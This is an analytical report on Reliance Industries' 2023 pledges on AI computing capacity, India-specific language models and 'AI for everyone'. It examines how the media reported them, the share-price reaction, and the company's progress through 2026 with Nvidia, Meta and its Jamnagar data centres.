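# Reliance Industries' 2023 pledges on AI computing capacity, India-specific models and AI for everyone

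## What Ambani told shareholders in August 2023 and how it was reported

Reliance Industries is an Indian conglomerate with businesses in energy, retail, media and telecommunications. Its chairman and managing director, Mukesh Ambani, made three pledges about artificial intelligence (AI) at the company's annual general meeting on 28 August 2023. Reliance would create up to 2,000 megawatts of computing capacity suitable for AI. Jio Platforms, its digital services company, wanted to lead the development of AI models specific to India. And Jio, the mobile and broadband operator that Jio Platforms owns, promised "AI to everyone, everywhere".

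The group was large enough for such pledges to matter. Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM- 28 August 2023* (2023) gives its revenue for the year to March 2023 as about 9.75 trillion rupees (close to $120 billion). Jio, launched seven years earlier, had more than 450 million customers in a country of 1.42 billion people. Jio Platforms already ran digital services for the group's other businesses, some of them using AI, and Ambani now wanted to sell the same services to outside companies.

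Ambani tends to keep big announcements for the AGM. The Week (2023) listed Jio's 4G service, the JioPhone handset and the group's move into packaged consumer goods among those of recent years. Business Standard's *RIL AGM LIVE* (2023) likened the speech to Warren Buffett's annual letters to shareholders and called it a "highly anticipated pageant". Reliance Industries publishes the text as a formal document, the Chairman's Statement, among its corporate announcements.

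### The AI passage

Ambani spent about 240 words on AI in a meeting that lasted almost three hours. He first named four "frontiers" of growth for Jio: mobile customers, home broadband, services for businesses, and expansion abroad. Together, he said, these could multiply Jio's revenue and profit. He then named AI as the fifth and "most exciting" frontier, but his forecast of higher revenue covered only the first four, and he gave no business case for AI.

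Ambani followed with two general sentences about a global AI revolution and India's need to harness it. He then said that the group was "rapidly augmenting" its talent pool to "swiftly assimilate the latest global innovations in AI", especially generative AI. Earlier in the speech, he had boasted that Jio had gone "from mere implementers to original creators" in 5G equipment, but on AI the stated aim was still the more modest one of absorbing what others had invented.

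Ambani next said that Jio Platforms "wants to lead the effort" to build India-specific AI models, along with "AI-powered solutions" in various fields, for the benefit of citizens, businesses and government. Because this is a statement of ambition, Jio Platforms could try to lead and fail, or put most of its effort into "solutions" that run on other companies' models, without breaking the pledge. Ambani did not explain what would make a model specific to India.

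Ambani used firmer language about computing capacity. He said India had the scale, data and talent, but also needed infrastructure that could handle AI's computational demands. "As this sector expands", he continued, "we stand committed to create up to 2000 MW of AI-ready computing capacity", at both cloud and edge locations. Cloud locations are large central data centres, and edge locations are small computing sites in the telecom network, close to users. A megawatt figure measures the electrical power a data centre can supply, not the number or speed of its chips. "AI-ready" means that the building has the power density, cooling and networking for AI chips, whether or not any are installed.

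"Stand committed" expresses an obligation, but two qualifications weaken it. "Up to" sets a maximum and no minimum, so 200 megawatts would satisfy the sentence as well as 2,000. The opening condition ties construction to the growth of "this sector", and Ambani did not say which sector, how much growth, or who would judge it. The condition can be read as ordinary prudence, since a data centre built far ahead of demand stands idle, but Reliance could still build much less than 2,000 megawatts and cite a slow market.

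It is also unclear whether "we" meant Jio or its parent, and so which of them would build and pay for the capacity. A few sentences earlier, "we" meant the whole Reliance group, but two sentences later, "our energy footprint in connectivity and digital services" sounds like Jio alone. The following month, though, NVIDIA, the American chipmaker, announced that Jio would manage the execution of an AI infrastructure project with Reliance.

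Ambani worded the third pledge most strongly. He introduced it as "my promise to our countrymen", a wider audience than the shareholders in the online meeting, and compared it to Jio's earlier promise of broadband for all, which he counted as delivered. "Today Jio promises AI to everyone, everywhere", he said. "And we shall deliver." He did not qualify the pledge with "up to" or any condition, but he also gave no product, price or number of users, so a listener could not have told from the speech what Jio would be giving to everyone.

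Ambani hedged the only pledge that included a number, while the pledge he called a promise contained nothing measurable. Other parts of the same speech were much more exact, so this vagueness was not simply the style of the occasion.

| Commitment in the speech | Ambani's verb | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| India-specific AI models | "wants to lead" | None | None |
| AI-ready computing capacity | "stand committed to create" | Up to 2,000 MW | None; "as this sector expands" |
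| AI for everyone | "promises" | "Everyone, everywhere" | None |
| Green energy for connectivity and digital services | "plan to shift" | "Most" of the energy used | Five years |
| JioAirFiber (home broadband over 5G) | "will launch" | None | 19 September 2023 |
| Solar equipment factory | "will target" | One integrated factory | In phases by the end of 2025 |
| Compressed biogas plants | "target is to establish" | 100 plants | Five years |
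| Manufacturing for new energy | "committed capital" | 750 billion rupees (about $9 billion) | None |

The only deadline in the AI passage is the five years Ambani gave for the green-energy plan, which he described between the computing pledge and the promise of AI for everyone. A hurried reader could easily apply that deadline to the 2,000 megawatts, but it covers only the source of electricity for Jio's existing kinds of business. Ambani gave no date, budget, site or supplier for the AI pledges themselves. He also didn't mention AI at the end of the speech, when he set out five goals for India's future, the closest of which was "Digital Tools Everywhere".

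### The coverage

Two Indian news agencies, the Press Trust of India (PTI) and Asian News International (ANI), supplied much of the reporting, and both stayed close to the speech. Rediff published PTI's story within two hours as *Jio promises AI to 'everyone, everywhere'* (2023), and Outlook Business ran the same text under a more emphatic headline, *Jio Outlines Mega AI Push In Its AGM*. PTI described Jio Platforms as "keen to lead" on models and kept "up to 2,000 MW" in its own summary, but it included the condition about the sector's growth only in a quotation near the end.

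ANI quoted the computing pledge in full, including its condition. ThePrint carried that story, as did Lokmat Times in *Jio promises Artificial Intelligence to everyone, everywhere* (2023), with a notice that no editor had reviewed the text. These reports are accurate, but because they are copies, the number of outlets that ran them shows only how widely the speech was reported and is not further evidence that Reliance had a plan to carry out the pledge.

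Journalists tended to drop the qualifications when they paraphrased the pledge. D'Cruze (2023), in *RIL AGM 2023*, wrote for Business Today that the company "has committed to creating 2000 MW", omitting both "up to" and the condition. Gupta (2023), in *3 Major Announcements Made at the 46th AGM of Reliance Industries*, did much the same for Entrepreneur India. Gupta kept a trace of the condition by writing that the capacity is there "to support the tech expansion", but this wording makes the expansion the purpose of the building work and no longer a limit on it.

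Analytics India Magazine's *Reliance Jio to Build Proprietary AI Models for India* keeps "up to 2,000 MW" in the article but drops "up to" in the box of key takeaways above it. Both say the company "is investing" in the capacity, though nothing in the speech indicated that work had started. National Herald's *Reliance* went further, saying Jio was already "working on creating a massive 2,000-MW AI computing capacity". The same article found no "crucial announcements" at the meeting.

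These small changes of wording greatly affect how one would later judge the pledge. Someone who had read only D'Cruze or Gupta would count 500 megawatts as a failure to deliver, even though it is within the "up to 2000" in the speech.

Headlines also made the pledge on models stronger. Ambani's "wants to lead the effort" became "to develop" in D'Cruze's headline and "to Build Proprietary AI Models" in Analytics India Magazine's. The magazine added the word "proprietary", since Ambani had not said who would own the models or whether outsiders could use them. Reports also differed on who "we" meant in the computing pledge, which D'Cruze attributed to Jio Platforms, National Herald to Jio, and Gupta to Reliance.

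Some of the coverage came from Reliance's own outlets. In the speech, Ambani referred to "our homegrown digital news platforms, Moneycontrol and Firstpost". On Firstpost, *AI Made for India, by India* (Das, 2023) kept "up to 2,000 megawatts" in the body of the story, but the summary line under the headline had "more than 2000 megawatts", which turned an upper limit into a minimum. This is the largest distortion in any of these reports, though it may well have been only carelessness. D'Cruze and Gupta, writing for outlets that Ambani did not list as Reliance's own, had also made the pledge sound firmer than it was.

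A few quotations differ slightly from the published speech. Storyboard18 and Analytics India Magazine both quote Ambani as asking for "AI-ready digital infrastructure", but the official text has only "digital infrastructure". Ambani may have added "AI-ready" when speaking. Storyboard18's quotation also omits the condition about the sector's growth, but PTI and ANI both quoted it, so a journalist seems to have cut it. Business Standard's live blog shortened the third pledge to "AI for all" and put the phrase in quotation marks.

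None of these reports explained where the electricity, the chips or the money would come from. Sonam Srivastava, founder of the investment firm Wright Research, came closest to scepticism. Quoted at length in *RIL shares settle lower after 46th AGM* (Mudgill, 2023), Srivastava listed AI with 5G and smart-home technology as ambitious plans, warned that expanding on so many fronts "could stretch resources", and advised investors to "tread carefully". The warning was about Reliance as a whole, and Srivastava did not examine the AI pledges separately.

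Other journalists wrote little about AI. The Week called AI "a big bet" but judged the succession more important, because Ambani had also announced that his children Isha, Akash and Anant would join the board. The magazine did not mention the 2,000 megawatts. The published script of The Core's business podcast the next morning, *Mukesh Ambani Unveils Succession Plans And A Range Of Blueprints* (2023), covers broadband, solar power, hydrogen and biogas but not the AI pledges.

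### The share price

Reliance's shares closed that day at 2,442.55 rupees on the Bombay exchange, down 1.11 per cent, while the Sensex, the exchange's main index, rose 0.17 per cent. The Wire noted that no other company in the index fell as far. Mudgill pointed out that the shares had also fallen on the day of the previous three AGMs, by 3.70 per cent in 2020, 2.34 per cent in 2021 and 0.83 per cent in 2022.

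Most of the decline happened during the meeting. According to Business Today (2023), the shares stood at 2,469.55 rupees as Ambani began to speak, almost exactly the previous day's close. By 3:15 pm they were at 2,440, according to Business Standard's live blog. The AI passage, which Ambani reached at about 2:43 pm, may not explain the fall, because in the same period shareholders also heard about 5G, retail and financial services, and did not hear what many of them were waiting for.

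Investors hoped that Ambani would say when Reliance meant to list its retail and telecom businesses separately on the stock market. Santosh Meena, head of research at the brokerage Swastika Investmart, told Mudgill that the shares fell because of "the absence of clear timelines" for those listings. Prashant Tapse of Mehta Equities, another brokerage, told The Week that investors had missed a "big-bang announcement" and already knew most of what was announced, such as JioAirFiber and the move into insurance. Neither analyst mentioned AI, so these comments don't show what they thought of the 2,000-megawatt computing pledge.

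The fall in Reliance's share price is therefore poor evidence that investors disbelieved the AI pledges. A share price on the day of a long-awaited speech mostly reflects the gap between what traders expected and what they heard, and the expectations here were about listings. Three of the four AGM-day falls came before Ambani made these pledges. He also gave no budget or date for the computing capacity, so analysts could not include it in forecasts of Reliance's costs or profits.

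## Up to 2,000 megawatts of AI-ready computing capacity

Computers that drew 2,000 megawatts (MW) around the clock would use about 17.5 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. India generated nearly 1,600 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, according to Reliance Industries' *Becoming A Deep-tech And Advanced Manufacturing Company* (2024), the text of Ambani's next AGM speech. At full size, Reliance's AI capacity would therefore have used roughly 1.1 per cent of the country's electricity.

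The pledged capacity was also large compared with the industry Reliance proposed to enter. Property consultancies estimated that all of India's commercial data centres had a combined capacity of somewhat under 1,000 MW in 2023, most of it for websites, storage and ordinary business software. Ambani pledged up to twice that for AI alone. By 2026 the national total had grown to about 1,500 MW, still below the upper limit of his pledge.

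### Electricity and chips

A company can give a data centre's capacity in megawatts when it announces the plan, finishes the building, connects the power, or fills the racks with working chips. Years can pass between the first stage and the last, and the data centre can't do any computing until chips are installed. Ambani pledged "AI-ready" capacity, so a finished building with power but no chips would count towards the pledge.

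Cooling and power conversion also use some of the electricity. Engineers measure this by dividing the power of the whole site by the power that reaches the computing equipment. If that ratio is 1.3, a reasonable assumption for a hot climate, a 2,000 MW site has about 1,540 MW for its computers. Ambani did not say whether the 2,000 MW described the site or the computers. The difference is about 460 MW, roughly half of the whole industry's capacity at the time.

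If all 2,000 MW reached the servers, it could run about 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip in 2023. This estimate is based on Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight of these chips and a specified maximum draw of about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip. The chip itself draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, and the rest goes to processors, memory, networking and fans.

Reliance's own claim from June 2026 implies a much higher number. *Reliance AGM 2026* (Yadav, 2026, Free Press Journal) reported that 120 MW of capacity could scale to more than 200,000 "H100-equivalent" chips. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing work, so a newer chip that does the work of three H100s counts as three. At Reliance's rate, 2,000 MW would hold 3.3 million H100-equivalents.

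| Basis of the estimate | Power per H100 or equivalent | Number per MW | Number at 2,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers, if all the power reaches them | 1.28 kW | 784 | 1.6 million |
| H100 servers, if the site needs 1.3 times their power | 1.66 kW | 603 | 1.2 million |
| Reliance's 2026 claim | 0.60 kW | 1,667 | 3.3 million |

Reliance's figure of 200,000 H100-equivalents on 120 MW works out at 0.6 kilowatts each. An H100 chip draws more than that by itself, so the figure cannot describe real H100s. It describes the GB300, a later Nvidia chip that uses more electricity but does far more computing with it. A rack of 72 GB300s draws about 135 kilowatts, so 120 MW would run between 49,000 and 64,000 of them, depending on how much power goes to cooling. Each would have to match three or four H100s for the total to pass 200,000.

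That is plausible for inference, or running a finished model to answer users. Newer chips do well at inference because they can use very low-precision arithmetic. Training, or building a model from data, usually needs more precision, and on the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, Nvidia rates the newer chip at only about two and a half times an H100. By that measure, the same 120 MW would be equivalent to perhaps 120,000 to 160,000 H100s. Yadav explicitly gave Reliance's smaller figure, for the first chips, in terms of inference, and the larger figure appears to use the same conversion.

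Chips do more work per watt every year, so a pledge measured in megawatts yields more computing the later a company fulfills it. If Reliance had filled 120 MW with H100s in 2024, it would have had between 72,000 and 94,000 of them, with less than half the computing capacity it now expects from the same electricity. This makes it hard to judge progress from chip counts, because Reliance could truthfully announce a huge number of H100-equivalents after building only a small fraction of the pledged megawatts.

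### The agreement with Nvidia

On 8 September 2023, eleven days after the AGM, Reliance and Nvidia announced a partnership. Nvidia would provide access to its GH200, a chip that combines a general-purpose processor with an AI processor of the H100's generation, and to DGX Cloud, a service that rents out AI supercomputing over the internet. The companies would build a system "over an order of magnitude more powerful" than India's fastest supercomputer. Reliance would use it for Jio's customers and offer computing to scientists, developers and startups across India. The deal also included a language model for India.

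The companies mentioned the 2,000 MW again in one sentence, writing that the system would sit in AI-ready data centres "that will eventually expand to 2,000 MW". They had replaced "up to" and the condition about the sector's growth with "eventually", which made the size firmer but left the date just as vague. They gave no number of chips, no price and no site, and Nvidia attached the usual legal notice that its forward-looking statements are not guarantees.

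The supercomputer was on a much smaller scale than the 2,000 MW. India's fastest machine on the TOP500 list of supercomputers in mid-2023 was AIRAWAT, in Pune, at about 8.5 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). Alps, a Swiss supercomputer made of GH200 chips, later reached about 435 petaflops on roughly 7 MW. At the same efficiency, Reliance and Nvidia could have built an 85-petaflop machine, ten times as fast as AIRAWAT, that used less than 2 MW, or about a thousandth of the capacity Ambani had mentioned.

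The agreement is good evidence that Reliance had a supplier and meant to start, but weak evidence for capacity anywhere near 2,000 MW, because equipment in a single large room could meet its only performance target.

### Jamnagar

Ambani named a site a year later, at the AGM of 29 August 2024. Reliance planned "gigawatt-scale AI-ready data centres in Jamnagar", the Gujarat district where it has its main refinery complex. It would also set up smaller inference sites at its own premises around the country and expand them as demand grew. This closely matches the 2023 plan, which also combined large central data centres with small sites near users and depended on demand.

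In the published text, Reliance Industries no longer gives the figure of 2,000 megawatts. I would not read this as a retreat, since two one-gigawatt centres would provide exactly that capacity.

 

It did leave shareholders with no figure to check, however, because "gigawatt-scale" has neither a minimum nor a maximum.

Ambani also said that the Jamnagar centres would run entirely on Reliance's own green energy. Much of that energy was to come from solar projects on leased wasteland in Kutch, 250 kilometres away. In the same speech, he said he expected these projects to start delivering power in phases from 2026. The data centres would have to share the supply, since he wanted the projects to meet the large needs of the group's existing businesses first.

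Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared with Ambani at Nvidia's AI summit in Mumbai on 24 October 2024. Nvidia would supply Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, for a one-gigawatt data centre that Reliance planned at Jamnagar. The plan updated the 2023 agreement with a newer chip and a definite site, but was half the maximum capacity pledged in 2023. At the same event, Nvidia named other Indian companies, including Tata Communications and Yotta Data Services, that were already installing its chips in large numbers.

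By the end of 2024, Reliance had not reported any AI capacity in operation at Jamnagar. In January 2025 Akash Ambani, Jio's chairman and Mukesh Ambani's son, said that work there had begun and would take 24 months. Sixteen months after the pledge, Reliance had a site and a supplier, and construction was at an early stage.

In August 2025, Mukesh Ambani announced a separate company for the project, Reliance Intelligence, a Reliance subsidiary for AI infrastructure and services. He had offered no business case for AI in 2023, but he called it "a new growth engine" at the 2025 AGM, according to Reliance Industries' transcript, *Reliance at the Forefront of Building a Deep-tech Economy for Viksit Bharat* (2025).

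Reliance gave a size and date for the first phase in June 2026, when Akash Ambani told shareholders that the company expected to commission 120 MW at Jamnagar by the end of the year, as quoted in Business Today's *Reliance Intelligence is building a sovereign AI backbone in Jamnagar* (2026). That is 6 per cent of 2,000 MW. According to Yadav, Reliance was already deploying a first batch of GB300 chips, equal to more than 75,000 H100s for inference. At Reliance's own conversion rate, those chips need about 45 MW, less than half of the first phase's capacity.

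"Deploying" can mean anything from unpacking chips to serving customers with them. As of early December 2026, the deadline is still weeks away, and the strongest public evidence shows that chips are being installed but not that 120 MW is in operation.

Reliance's planned spending on AI infrastructure has grown faster than its construction. At the 2026 AGM, Mukesh Ambani outlined $110 billion of investment in AI infrastructure over seven years, according to The Next Web's *Jio Platforms files for India's largest-ever IPO*. That is nearly $16 billion a year, compared with the roughly $22 billion a year the group invested in all its businesses in the three years to March 2024. Estimates of the cost of a gigawatt of AI data centre, including chips, run from about $35 billion to $60 billion, so $110 billion could pay for roughly two or three gigawatts. The budget, outlined nearly three years after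 Reliance pledged up to 2,000 megawatts, is therefore about the right size for that pledge. It is still only a plan, and Reliance can slow the spending if customers don't come.

Jio Platforms' planned public share sale offers little evidence about the 2,000 MW. The company filed an updated prospectus on 14 October 2026, according to VCCircle's *Mukesh Ambani's Jio files updated prospectus for record India IPO* (2026). In the summary of its June draft, Jio Platforms planned to spend the proceeds on repaying its telecom subsidiary's debts and on general corporate purposes. Building large data centres was not among the five growth strategies it listed. Ambani made the computing pledge in the part of his 2023 speech about Jio, but the large sites now belong to Reliance Intelligence.

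### Meta's data centre

On 10 June 2026 Reliance and Meta, the American owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, announced a second project at Jamnagar. Reliance will build a 168 MW data centre within two years, with an option to enlarge it, and Meta will lease capacity there. According to The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026), which quotes the companies' joint statement, Reliance will design, build and run the site and supply its renewable power and network connections. Chips are not listed among the things Reliance will provide. Meta invested $5.7 billion in Reliance's Jio Platforms in 2020 and still holds almost 10 per cent of it.

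Whether this centre counts towards the pledge depends on how one reads the pledge. It counts if the pledge is taken literally, because Reliance will have created AI-ready capacity at a large central site, and Ambani never said who had to use it. It would still count if the chips were Meta's, because "AI-ready" referred only to the building, the power and the cooling.

Ambani had justified the capacity by India's need for infrastructure that could handle AI, and eleven days later Reliance promised computing to Indian scientists, developers and startups. But the companies say that the new centre "will serve Meta's global infrastructure", including its core business. An Indian startup that can't find affordable chips gains nothing directly from a centre that serves Meta. It could gain indirectly, because a tenant of Meta's size gives Reliance steady income and experience of building at this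 scale, which could make later centres for Indian customers cheaper. Meta's Indian users may also get faster services, though the companies made no such commitment.

It makes sense to count the 168 MW towards the 2,000 MW, but not towards any claim about computing for India. Reliance has 288 MW under way or under contract, about 14 per cent of 2,000 MW, or 6 per cent if the 168 MW is excluded. If both projects finish on time, Reliance will reach 288 MW in June 2028, almost five years after the speech.

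### Whether Reliance could miss the target

Ambani's pledge made headlines for its 2,000 MW figure, but a critic can fairly object that it is almost impossible to break, because it sets no minimum or deadline and depends on the sector's growth. Taken literally, it would fail only if Reliance built nothing or openly abandoned the plan.

A fixed schedule would arguably have been foolish. In August 2023 nobody knew how much AI computing Indian companies would pay for, and customers around the world were waiting months for Nvidia's best chips. Chips also lose value quickly, so it is ordinary good management to build in phases as customers appear. A company that had rushed to fill its data centres with H100s would now be competing against companies with GB300s, which do two or three times as much inference with the same electricity.

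Chip scarcity can account for a small start in 2024, but hardly for no start at all. Yotta took delivery of about 4,000 H100s early that year, so an Indian buyer could get them. But 4,000 H100s need only about 5 MW, which suggests how far anyone in India was from filling a gigawatt.

The reply justifies the missing deadline much better than the missing minimum. Ambani could have promised a first 100 MW within three years and left the rest to demand. In the same 2023 speech he set a target of 100 compressed biogas plants in five years, and a year later he told shareholders that Reliance was on its way to 55 by 2025. Biogas also depends on markets and suppliers, but shareholders could follow that target from year to year. For computing capacity, Reliance told them "up to 2000 MW" in 2023 and "gigawatt-scale" a year later, without saying how much it had built.

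Most listeners in 2023 would have understood Ambani to mean that Reliance seriously intended to build about 2,000 MW within a reasonable time, say by the end of the decade. That pledge is still open. To meet it, Reliance would have to add more than 1,700 MW in the thirty months after Meta's centre is due. The two projects at Jamnagar are easier to judge because Reliance has given each a size and a deadline, 120 MW by 31 December 2026 and 168 MW by June 2028.

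## India-specific AI models

Ambani did not say what he meant by "India-specific AI models", and the phrase could describe four different things:

- A foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model, that an Indian company trains from scratch with Indian languages in the data from the start.
- A foreign model that an Indian company trains further on Indian data. In 2024 Krutrim, the AI company of the Ola ride-hailing group, was adapting Mistral NeMo 12B in this way, according to NVIDIA's *India Enterprises Serve Over a Billion Local Language Speakers*.
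- An application, such as a crop-advice service, that sends its users' questions to another company's model and leaves the model unchanged.
- Any model at all, so long as it runs on computers in India.

The wording of the 2023 speech slightly narrows what could count as an India-specific model. Ambani wanted Jio Platforms to lead in "developing" models, which rules out only hosting them. He also listed "AI-powered solutions" separately, so an application alone should not count. Training a model from scratch and adapting a foreign one both still fit, though they differ greatly in cost and difficulty.

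### Why Indian languages are difficult

Language models learn from text, and most Indian languages have little of it online. Hindi has more than 500 million speakers but makes up well under 1 per cent of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, and smaller Indian languages make up even less.

Indian languages also take more computing power to process because of how models split text into pieces called tokens. Developers choose the list of possible tokens by analysing sample text. If the sample is mostly English, a common English word gets its own token, while the model has to build a Hindi or Tamil word from several shorter ones.

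When the Bengaluru startup Sarvam AI released its Sarvam-1 model in October 2024, it reported that existing multilingual models often needed 4 to 8 tokens per word in Indian scripts, against about 1.4 in English. A 100-word answer would therefore take about 140 tokens in English and 400 to 800 in an Indian language. Because a model does a round of computation for every token it writes, the Indian-language answer takes roughly three to six times as much computation and arrives more slowly. Sarvam created its own token list, which reduced the number to between 1.4 and 2.1 per word.

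### The model promised with Nvidia

Reliance and Nvidia agreed in September 2023 to develop "India's own foundation large language model", trained on the country's many languages, according to Nvidia. Jensen Huang said Reliance could now build "its own large language models". *Reliance, Tata cos sign AI partnerships with Nvidia* (Das, 2023, in Mint) quoted the promise but summed up Jio's task as a "framework" for using generative AI in local languages. A framework would be less demanding to build because it could run on another company's model.

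Reliance and Nvidia have not publicly released the promised model. Ambani did not mention it when he reviewed Jio's AI work at the August 2024 AGM. The Economist's *Can Mukesh Ambani pull off his biggest gamble yet* (May 2026) mentions the plan but names no resulting model, and Ambani named none when he described Reliance's AI work the following month. Some research probably took place, since he said in 2024 that the group had filed patents on large language models. Jio may even use its own model somewhere in its services, but if Reliance had built India's own foundation model, it would have had every reason to announce it.

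In October 2024, Nvidia released a Hindi model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which was separate from the model Reliance pledged in 2023. Nvidia made it by shrinking a larger model of its own, and the first user it named was Tech Mahindra, an Indian IT company.

The other release was SUTRA, a model from Two Platforms that handles more than 50 languages, including Indian ones. Reliance had bought a 25 per cent stake in the Silicon Valley company for $15 million in 2022, Analytics India Magazine reported. Bendale, Sapienza and colleagues (2024) reported in *SUTRA* that the model beat GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, by 20 to 30 per cent on multilingual versions of a standard exam-style test. This is probably the closest Reliance has come to a language model with published results, but it came from a small investment that Reliance made before the pledge.

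### BharatGPT and Hanooman

Akash Ambani told students at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay on 27 December 2023 that Jio had been "working on a project" with the institute to launch a "Bharat GPT programme", according to NDTV. He gave no details. But a person close to the company said in Inc42's *Reliance Jio Working With IIT-Bombay To Launch Bharat GPT* that the talks were preliminary and the two sides had agreed nothing.

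Eight weeks later, the BharatGPT group showed a video of a model called Hanooman at a technology conference in Mumbai. In the video, a motorcycle mechanic asked it questions in Tamil and a banker asked it questions in Hindi. Bloomberg News' *AI Model Backed by Asia's Richest Person to Launch in March* (2024) described the group as eight universities and an arm of Reliance, with backing from Jio and the Indian government. Lokmat Times reported plans for 11 Indian languages and four model sizes, from 1.5 billion to 40 billion parameters, all open for others to use.

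*4 Key Features About Reliance's New AI Hanooman* (Pillai, 2024) gave Reliance a larger role, saying that the company had developed the model with nine IITs and that Mukesh Ambani had introduced it. The article also called the model's maker, Seetha Mahalaxmi Healthcare (SML), "Ambani's company".

SML's founder, Vishnu Vardhan, denied that Reliance backed Hanooman, according to Prag News' *SML founder Vishnu Vardhan says Hanooman AI is not backed by Reliance*. The company's announcement, published in Lokmat Times as *SML & BharatGPT Ecosystem Unveils 'Hanooman'* (2024), presented the models as SML's work with IIT Bombay's BharatGPT ecosystem. The ownership supports Vardhan's denial, since SML and 3AI Holding, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, agreed to own half of Hanooman each, according to Entrepreneur India's *3AI and SML Partner to Jointly Own GenAI platform Hanooman*. The partners they listed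 when they launched it later in 2024 included HP and the data-centre company Yotta but not Reliance, according to CXOToday's *From India to the World*.

These accounts are consistent if Jio supported the university group in some way but put no money into SML. Either way, Hanooman doesn't count towards Reliance's pledge. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, the IIT Bombay professor who spoke for the group, did tell Bloomberg that Jio would build customised models for specific uses. Jio has not publicly released any under the BharatGPT name.

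IIT Bombay continued with public money. In September 2024 the government launched BharatGen, a project led by the institute to build models for Indian languages (Department of Science and Technology, *Launch of BharatGen*). The department put the project's funding at 2.35 billion rupees (about $28 million) and named only academic institutions as members. That funding equals about 6 per cent of the 36.4 billion rupees Reliance spent on research and development across all its businesses in the year to March 2024.

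### Jio Brain and the turn to partners

The AI project Ambani described in August 2024 was Jio Brain, which he called "a comprehensive suite of tools and platforms that span the entire AI lifecycle" in Reliance Industries' *Chairman's Statement* (2024). Jio was using it to speed up decisions and predict customers' needs, and was starting to extend it to other Reliance companies. Ambani hoped to sell it to outside businesses later.

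Despite its name, Jio Brain is a set of tools for running AI models and other software, not a language model. A company could use such tools to run its own model, an American one, or simple forecasting software with no language ability.

In the same speech, Ambani said Reliance would work with global technology companies to bring "the most advanced AI models" to India. It is unclear whether this was a change of course. In 2023 he had wanted Jio Platforms to lead in developing such models, but he had also spoken of assimilating the latest global innovations, and he presented the 2024 partnerships as running "in parallel" with Reliance's own work.

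In the 2024 speech, he said he was on track with the promise of AI for everyone, but reported no progress on a foundation model. He also gave new prominence to location, assuring shareholders that the models and services would be "hosted within India's borders". Hosting models in India protects Indian data, but the models themselves need not be Indian. The speech shifted the emphasis of the 2023 pledge, and agreements the following year changed the company's course.

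### The joint venture with Meta

At the August 2025 AGM, Reliance announced a joint venture with Meta to sell AI to Indian businesses. The product would run on Llama, Meta's family of models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify under Meta's licence. Companies could customise a model for work such as customer service or finance, or buy ready-made tools for their industry. The partners committed about 8.55 billion rupees ($100 million), 70 per cent from Reliance and 30 per cent from Meta, according to Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Meta Partner for Enterprise AI Solutions for India* (2025). That is less than a thousandth of the $110 billion that Reliance later outlined for AI infrastructure.

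The venture has moved slowly. Reliance said in October 2025 that it had set up the company (Storyboard18, *Reliance and Meta launch Rs 855 crore JV*, 2025). The venture hired Parminder Singh as chief executive in April 2026, and Akash Ambani called the appointment a "critical first step" towards assembling a team (Reliance Industries, *Reliance Enterprise Intelligence Limited Appoints Parminder Singh as Chief Executive Officer*, 2026). The same release says Meta's 30 per cent stake is in the joint venture. The Economist seems to have been mistaken when it reported the following month that Meta had taken a stake of about a third in Reliance Intelligence itself.

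Reliance's word "customise" covers both training a model further and connecting it to a customer's documents. If an Indian insurer used this service to train Llama further on Hindi and Marathi claims, it would change the model's parameters and produce a new model, which one could fairly call India-specific if it handled Indian claims better than the original. If the insurer only connected Llama to its documents so that the model could look things up, it would have built an application using the original model.

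Even the stronger version would satisfy only a modest reading of the 2023 pledge, and it would not be the foundation model that Reliance and Nvidia had promised. Meta would have done the most expensive part of the development, and the insurer would probably keep the result private, so nobody outside could test it. Many Indian companies also keep their records in English, and adapting a model to those records would add knowledge of Indian business without improving its ability in Indian languages.

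### Services in 22 languages

Reliance took up language again in June 2026, when Mukesh Ambani promised services "designed to be accessible in 22 Indian languages", the number listed in India's constitution. FinTech BizNews' *Reliance Intelligence Building AI Services In 22 Indian Languages* (2026) prints his speech in full. He contrasted Jio, which he said was building AI "natively" in Indian languages, with global companies that build in English and translate afterwards. Yadav attributed the same point to Akash Ambani.

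A service can be "accessible" in Tamil by translating questions into English and the answers back into Tamil. Building "natively" suggests more, that the model was trained on Tamil, but this is also true of some foreign models. Google's Gemini can already answer in Tamil without a separate translation step, and Ambani named Google and Meta as partners in the same part of the speech. The new services could therefore run on Gemini or Llama and still fit his description.

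Ambani did not name a model behind the services or give its size or test results. As of early December 2026, Reliance and Jio have not released a general-purpose language model of their own that outsiders can examine. Outsiders therefore cannot check the claim about language quality, though Reliance could easily change this by publishing scores on an existing test for Indian languages.

Other Indian developers have meanwhile released models. Sarvam trained Sarvam-1, which has 2 billion parameters, from scratch on ten Indian languages and English, and followed it in early 2026 with models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. In November 2026 the government launched Chariot-1, which Chariot Artificial Intelligence had developed under the state's IndiaAI Mission, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Its largest language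 model has about 11 billion parameters, and a companion model produces speech in English and ten Indian languages, according to Faisal's *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (2026). That title is wrong to call the models India's first, because Sarvam released its models earlier. All these models are probably far weaker than the best American ones, but they are available for people to try.

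### Whether Reliance should build its own

Lack of computing power does not explain why Reliance has no such model. Sarvam said it trained Sarvam-1 in five days on 1,024 Nvidia chips. That is about 123,000 chip-hours, which would cost perhaps $300,000 to rent at $2.50 per chip-hour. Preparing the data, paying researchers and running failed experiments cost much more, and a large model needs many times as much computing power. Still, Reliance could have afforded a small model long before it had a data centre at Jamnagar.

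A venture capitalist in Bangalore told The Economist that Reliance would struggle to attract top developers to its AI business. The magazine also doubted that a hierarchy suited to refineries would suit work that depends on tolerating failure.

The main argument for building a model from scratch is control. The developer can choose the token list, collect speech and text in neglected languages, and decide what the model should know about Indian law or farming. It also doesn't depend on another company's plans. Meta, for example, could stop releasing open models or change the licence on new ones. Depending on another company is less risky with Llama than with Gemini, because Reliance can keep running a Llama model it has already downloaded, though that model would gradually fall behind newer ones.

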